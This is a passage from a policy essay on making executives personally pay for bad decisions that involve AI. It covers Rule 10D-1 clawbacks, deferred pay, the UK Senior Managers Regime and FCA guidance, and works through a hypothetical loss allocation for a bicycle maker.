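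Since December 2023, SEC Rule 10D-1 has required every company on a major American stock exchange to have a policy for recovering excess incentive pay from current and former executive officers, going back three years. The rule applies to simple mistakes as well as misconduct, according to National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2025). If an executive received a $1 million bonus and would have earned $700,000 on the corrected figures, she owes $300,000. The company may not reimburse her or pay for insurance against the loss. The rule doesn't cover salary or shares she receives just for staying in the job.

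Neither law would affect the appliance maker's executives. Their company recorded the $900 million purchase correctly and wrote it down when the thermostat business failed. A write-down reflects new facts, so the company doesn't have to correct its earlier accounts, and an executive who received a bonus for completing the purchase can keep it. Executives are more exposed if they use AI in the accounting itself. If a model counts sales too early and the company has to restate its revenue, executives must repay the excess pay even if they had tested the model thoroughly.

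The sums recovered have been small so far. Ervine (2026), in *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks*, reports a count by the pay consultant Mark Borges of 118 companies that had disclosed the results of a recovery analysis under the rule. Of these, 19 found that executives owed money. Those 19 companies had recovered $9.8 million in total, and the median recovery was $193,000. Two companies had waived repayment, one because it couldn't reach its former executives.

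Congress authorised a clawback after a restatement "due to the material noncompliance" of a company with its reporting duties, and Latham & Watkins' *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful* (2025) argues that the SEC's rule is already unlawfully broad. Extending the rule to bad decisions would almost certainly require a new statute.

### Voluntary clauses and deferred pay

Companies can write broader clawback clauses into their own pay plans. About two-thirds of the companies in a survey by the pay consultancy FW Cook covered more executives than the SEC requires, and about two-thirds covered more kinds of pay, according to Intelligize's *Companies Going Above and Beyond Clawback Requirements*. Many could recover pay without a restatement if an executive had committed misconduct or broken company policy.

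A clause like that could cover an executive who hid ten unfavourable AI forecasts from the board, particularly if company policy required her to disclose them, but not one who honestly relied on a poor forecast. The board also has to be willing to use the clause. Wells Fargo's board took back about $75 million from two former executives in 2017 over accounts that employees had opened without customers' permission, but by then the scandal had reached Congress. A board that approved the failed decision has less reason to act, because the executive may respond by revealing what the directors knew.

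Deferred pay avoids some of these problems because the company still holds the money. Troutman Pepper (2022) notes that clawback policies usually let a company cancel pay an executive hasn't received yet, so it doesn't have to sue her for money she may have spent. If the deferred pay is in shares, it also loses value when the company does, without anyone having to prove she did something wrong.

Pay has to be delayed long enough for bad decisions to show. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann calculated that the top five executives took out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman Brothers in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, when both banks collapsed. They lost a great deal on the shares they still held, but kept what they had already cashed. Large British banks must now defer at least 40% of the bonuses of staff who can expose them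 to serious risks, and must be able to cut or recover bonuses after a material failure of risk management. In 2025 regulators shortened the deferral period for the most senior bankers to four years. That would be long enough for the thermostat purchase, which failed within eighteen months, but perhaps not for a factory that takes three years to build.

### The UK Senior Managers Regime

Britain also makes individual leaders of financial firms answer to a regulator. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016 in response to the financial crisis, each firm divides its business among named senior managers and describes each one's area in a formal statement. These managers must take "reasonable steps" to prevent regulatory breaches in their areas, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on AI in retail finance. The FCA or the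 Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, can fine or ban those who don't. The FCA's rules forbid firms from paying such fines for employees or insuring against them.

This goes beyond a clawback because it doesn't depend on the accounts, but it still requires a regulatory breach. If a bank carefully considers a lawful acquisition and then loses £200 million on it, its senior managers have probably broken no rule.

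A case about the bank TSB suggests how the regime might apply to AI. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system built by an outside supplier. The move went badly wrong, affecting 5.2 million customers, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. The PRA fined the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2023). He had failed to make sure that TSB had "obtained sufficient assurance" from the supplier, according to City AM's *TSB Bank’s ex-chief information officer fined more than £80,000 over IT debacle*. A manager who installs an AI model because the vendor said it was ready could be making the same mistake.

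Abarca's fine was about 0.17% of the £48.65 million that regulators fined the bank. It was probably still painful, because he had to pay it himself and the enforcement action is attached to his name.

Such cases are rare. In the regime's first five years or so, the FCA opened 34 investigations and took one successful enforcement action, according to Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*. Linklaters' *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA investigation?* found about one open investigation for every 5,000 senior manager posts. Some recent cases had little to do with business decisions. The FCA decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, the chief executive of BancTrust, £99,600 for not telling it about matters it would have expected to hear about. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* connects this to a wider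 trend of cases about candour with regulators.

A small number of cases doesn't prove that the regime has failed, because managers who fear a fine may take more care. The PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) says the regime is widely regarded as having made firms safer, though the PRA is describing its own rules. The government wants to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. Most of the first changes took effect in April 2026 and simplified matters such as criminal record checks and the forms describing each manager's job. A bill that was in the House of Lords in July would let firms fill some posts by notifying the regulator instead of asking for approval first, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). Neither the first changes nor the bill would remove the duty to take reasonable steps.

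#### What the regulators said about AI

In 2025 the FCA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it would rely on its existing, technology-neutral rules instead of writing new ones for AI. Neither the FCA nor the PRA saw a need for a dedicated senior manager for AI. The committee replied in January 2026 that the regulators were not doing enough. It asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need before they use AI, according to Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm.

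On 19 October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in areas including governance and accountability (LawFuel, *Law & AI*, 2026). David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, complains that the examples shine "little light on regulatory expectations" (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). In November, the FCA reminded firms in a statement on AI agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026).

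It is therefore fairly clear who is responsible, but not how much care is enough. Addleshaw Goddard imagines a manager who approves an AI tool after a successful pilot. The tool cuts customers' wait for a decision from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the result is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and seriously harms customers. Advisers had warned the manager that it might behave unexpectedly, and he had put imperfect safeguards in place. The firm thinks there are strong arguments that he isn't personally to blame, but considers the matter arguable.

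How far a manager is held responsible should depend partly on what he did after the AI tool was launched. If the tool handles 100,000 customers a year and fails about 5,000 of them, a manager who samples its decisions every week could find the problem after a hundred or so failures and switch it off. One who waits for the annual report would let nearly all 5,000 happen, even if he had chosen the tool just as carefully.

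Mills finds that the regime works well when an AI system recommends and a person decides, although the person may need to challenge the recommendation effectively. Problems begin when a person only authorises actions the AI has prepared, and become serious when the AI acts by itself and people monitor the results. The regime is therefore easy to apply to a chief executive who asks a chatbot about an acquisition, since she plainly made the decision. It is harder to apply when a lending model approves thousands of loans a day, because the regulator has to judge how well someone supervised it.

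Mills also explains that fining the company may not be enough, because a firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as "a priced risk", another cost of growing fast. The firm can't treat a fine on its head of lending that way if it isn't allowed to pay the fine for her.

### Proposals to reach further

Tsetis (2026) argues in a Fortune commentary that AI executives should face personal legal consequences for knowingly putting the public at risk, for example by releasing a system they know is dangerous, ignoring warnings from their safety teams or hiding problems from regulators. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. Tsetis co-founded the supplement maker Nutrafol and invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI. He says his own liability at Nutrafol made him look for dangers that weren't on any checklist.

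His proposal covers leaders who build AI, so it wouldn't apply to the appliance maker, which only used AI. A legislature could extend the idea to the dairy's chief executive if she knew that the model was skipping dangerous trucks. The word "knowingly" protects honest leaders, but as in oversight cases, a prosecutor would have to prove what she knew, and a leader who expects this may prefer not to ask about the model's mistakes.

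A legislature could also deal with carelessness by barring exculpation when directors rely on advice they haven't examined. Delaware could amend section 102(b)(7) so that a charter no longer excuses directors who approve a major purchase when nobody has asked what the forecast assumes. At the appliance maker, at least five of the nine directors might then face a substantial likelihood of liability, so the shareholder's suit could survive the demand requirement. The rule would be easy to satisfy, since one director could ask one question and have the secretary record it. It would also encourage lawyers to search every failed purchase for a question that nobody asked. Courts would need to limit the rule to omissions that were obvious and important, as the failure to ask about the two customers was.

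If insurers paid the resulting settlements, the directors would still lose little. An uninsurable share would make the person who decided pay part of any settlement herself. Germany already has a similar rule in section 93 of its Stock Corporation Act. When a company insures its management board, each manager must bear at least 10% of a loss, up to a cap of at least one and a half times her fixed annual pay. But managers can buy separate insurance for their part, so a rule meant to keep the cost with them would have to forbid that too. It would also have to apply to settlements in which nobody admits fault, since most cases end that way.

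### The $100 million loss under each rule

Rule 10D-1 wouldn't reach the bicycle maker's chief executive, because her false statement about signed orders wasn't in the accounts and the company recorded its factory correctly. Suppose, however, that she had received a $2 million bonus for the rise in the share price, and that the company's own policy let it recover bonuses after misconduct. Alternatively, suppose the law made her pay 10% of the $20 million investor settlement, also $2 million, and reduced the insurer's payment by that amount. All the other assumptions remain the same, and taxes and legal costs are again left out:

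| Who | Existing rules, including Rule 10D-1 | Company recovers the $2 million bonus | 10% of the settlement is uninsurable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | $524,000 | $2.514 million | $2.524 million |
| Suing investors | $21.92 million | $21.12 million | $21.92 million |
| Other continuing shareholders | $62.356 million | $61.166 million | $62.356 million |
| Insurer | $15 million | $15 million | $13 million |
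| Vendor | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| **Total** | **$100 million** | **$100 million** | **$100 million** |

She pays nearly five times as much under either rule, but different people benefit. The clawback reduces the company's loss to $102.8 million, so shareholders gain, including her, slightly, through her own shares. The uninsurable share saves the insurer $2 million, which shareholders get back only if the company's premiums fall. A legislature could count her payment towards the company's $5 million retention, and the loss would then be divided as it is under the clawback.

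The clawback is also a weak deterrent because it only takes back what she gained. If she thinks she has a one in four chance of getting caught, she can expect to keep $1.5 million of the $2 million. She would expect to lose money by lying only if she had to give up more than $8 million when caught.

If she had told investors the truth, there would have been no misconduct and probably no settlement, so neither rule would have cost her anything. She would still have lost money on the decision itself if she held deferred shares. Suppose the company was worth $400 million before the loss and she held $4 million in unvested shares. Without the settlement or the vendor's payment, the company would have lost $100 million, a quarter of its value, and her unvested shares would have fallen by $1 million.

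### The case against making leaders pay

Critics fear that personal liability would make leaders turn down risks their shareholders want them to take, but this depends largely on how much the leaders could lose. In the earlier example, a director who expected to gain $180,000 from a project would reject it if she might have to share a $300 million loss. If a rule capped her loss at $300,000, with the same 40% chance of failure and one in twenty chance of having to pay if it failed, her expected cost would be only $6,000. She would still want the project, and on these figures the cap could rise to $9 million before she changed her mind. People who dread a large loss would reject the project at a lower cap than that, so keeping the cap low matters more than the arithmetic suggests.

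Nevada sharply limited the personal liability of directors and officers in 2001. Donelson and Yust (2014), in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, found that the value and operating performance of companies incorporated there then declined relative to other companies. If fear of lawsuits had mainly been stopping good decisions, we would expect both to have improved. But many Nevada companies are small, and the study can't show what would happen if a state made its directors pay far more than they do now.

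Leaders might also avoid useful tools. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Treasury Committee seems to have heard evidence that unclear rules and concern about personal liability may be slowing the adoption of AI. This could hurt customers. In the firm's example, the tool would have given most of them a much faster decision. Leaders have more reason to avoid AI if they are liable for using it however carefully they checked it than if they are liable only for skipping checks they could reasonably have made.

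Critics also say it is unfair to hold managers responsible for systems they don't fully understand. The FCA has replied that it is reasonable to expect a senior manager to understand the risks in her own area (HCR Law, *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts*, 2026). To do that, she mainly needs to know how often a model fails and whom the failures hurt. If nobody can tell her, she has a good reason not to use the model yet.

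Good candidates might refuse the job, or ask for more money to take it. The best evidence comes from Rule 10D-1. According to Leeds School of Business' *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting, not executive pay* (2025), a working paper using data from 2019 to 2024 found that companies responded to the rule by improving their financial reporting, and that it didn't lead them to pay chief executives more or move away from performance-based pay. Michael Dambra, one of the researchers, said that some companies tied more of their chief executives' pay to measures subject to the clawback (University at Buffalo (2025)). These results are encouraging, but a median recovery of $193,000 is unlikely to deter many candidates, while a rule that could make someone lose her house might.

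The objection that blame would fall on whoever signed is harder to answer. The bank clerk who has to approve 300 loan recommendations a day is already in that position, and an executive who faces a personal fine has even more reason to put someone else's name on the form. The Senior Managers Regime limits this by naming the responsible person in advance and covering only senior posts. Addleshaw Goddard thinks a senior manager is unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to colleagues in charge of technology or risk. The regime doesn't eliminate the problem, since the PRA fined TSB's chief information officer but not its chief executive. A rule on AI should likewise apply to the person who could have changed the system or stopped using it.

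### Whether the rules should mention AI

A rule that applied only to AI-assisted decisions would be easy to avoid. If the appliance maker bought the same forecast from a bank, its directors would face less liability for failing to question it, even if the bank's analysts had used AI. An executive could also not disclose using a chatbot. Courts would have to decide whether a spreadsheet with automatic forecasting counted as AI, although shareholders would have lost the same $900 million either way.

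A penalty for using AI would be justified if AI advice were more dangerous than human advice, but the evidence for that is mixed. Executives who consulted ChatGPT became overconfident, yet the best systems now forecast about as well as professionals. Such a penalty would discourage careful users as well as careless ones. It could also lead boards to rely on worse forecasts because a person wrote them.

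General rules on pay and liability therefore make more sense than AI-specific ones. Directors should have to ask what an important forecast assumes, whether a person or an AI produced it. An executive who hides a warning should lose the same bonus whether it came from a consultant or a chatbot. A general rule can still exclude a bad excuse. California's AB 316, for example, stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted by itself, but it doesn't make anyone liable merely for using AI.

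AI needs separate treatment when it makes decisions that no person sees. A manager can't take reasonable steps to supervise a lending model if nobody has told her how often to test it, what error rate is too high or who may switch it off. Regulators could answer those questions in guidance and update it as the systems change, without changing who is liable. The FCA's examples of good and poor practice are a start, but they would be more useful to managers if they included numbers.
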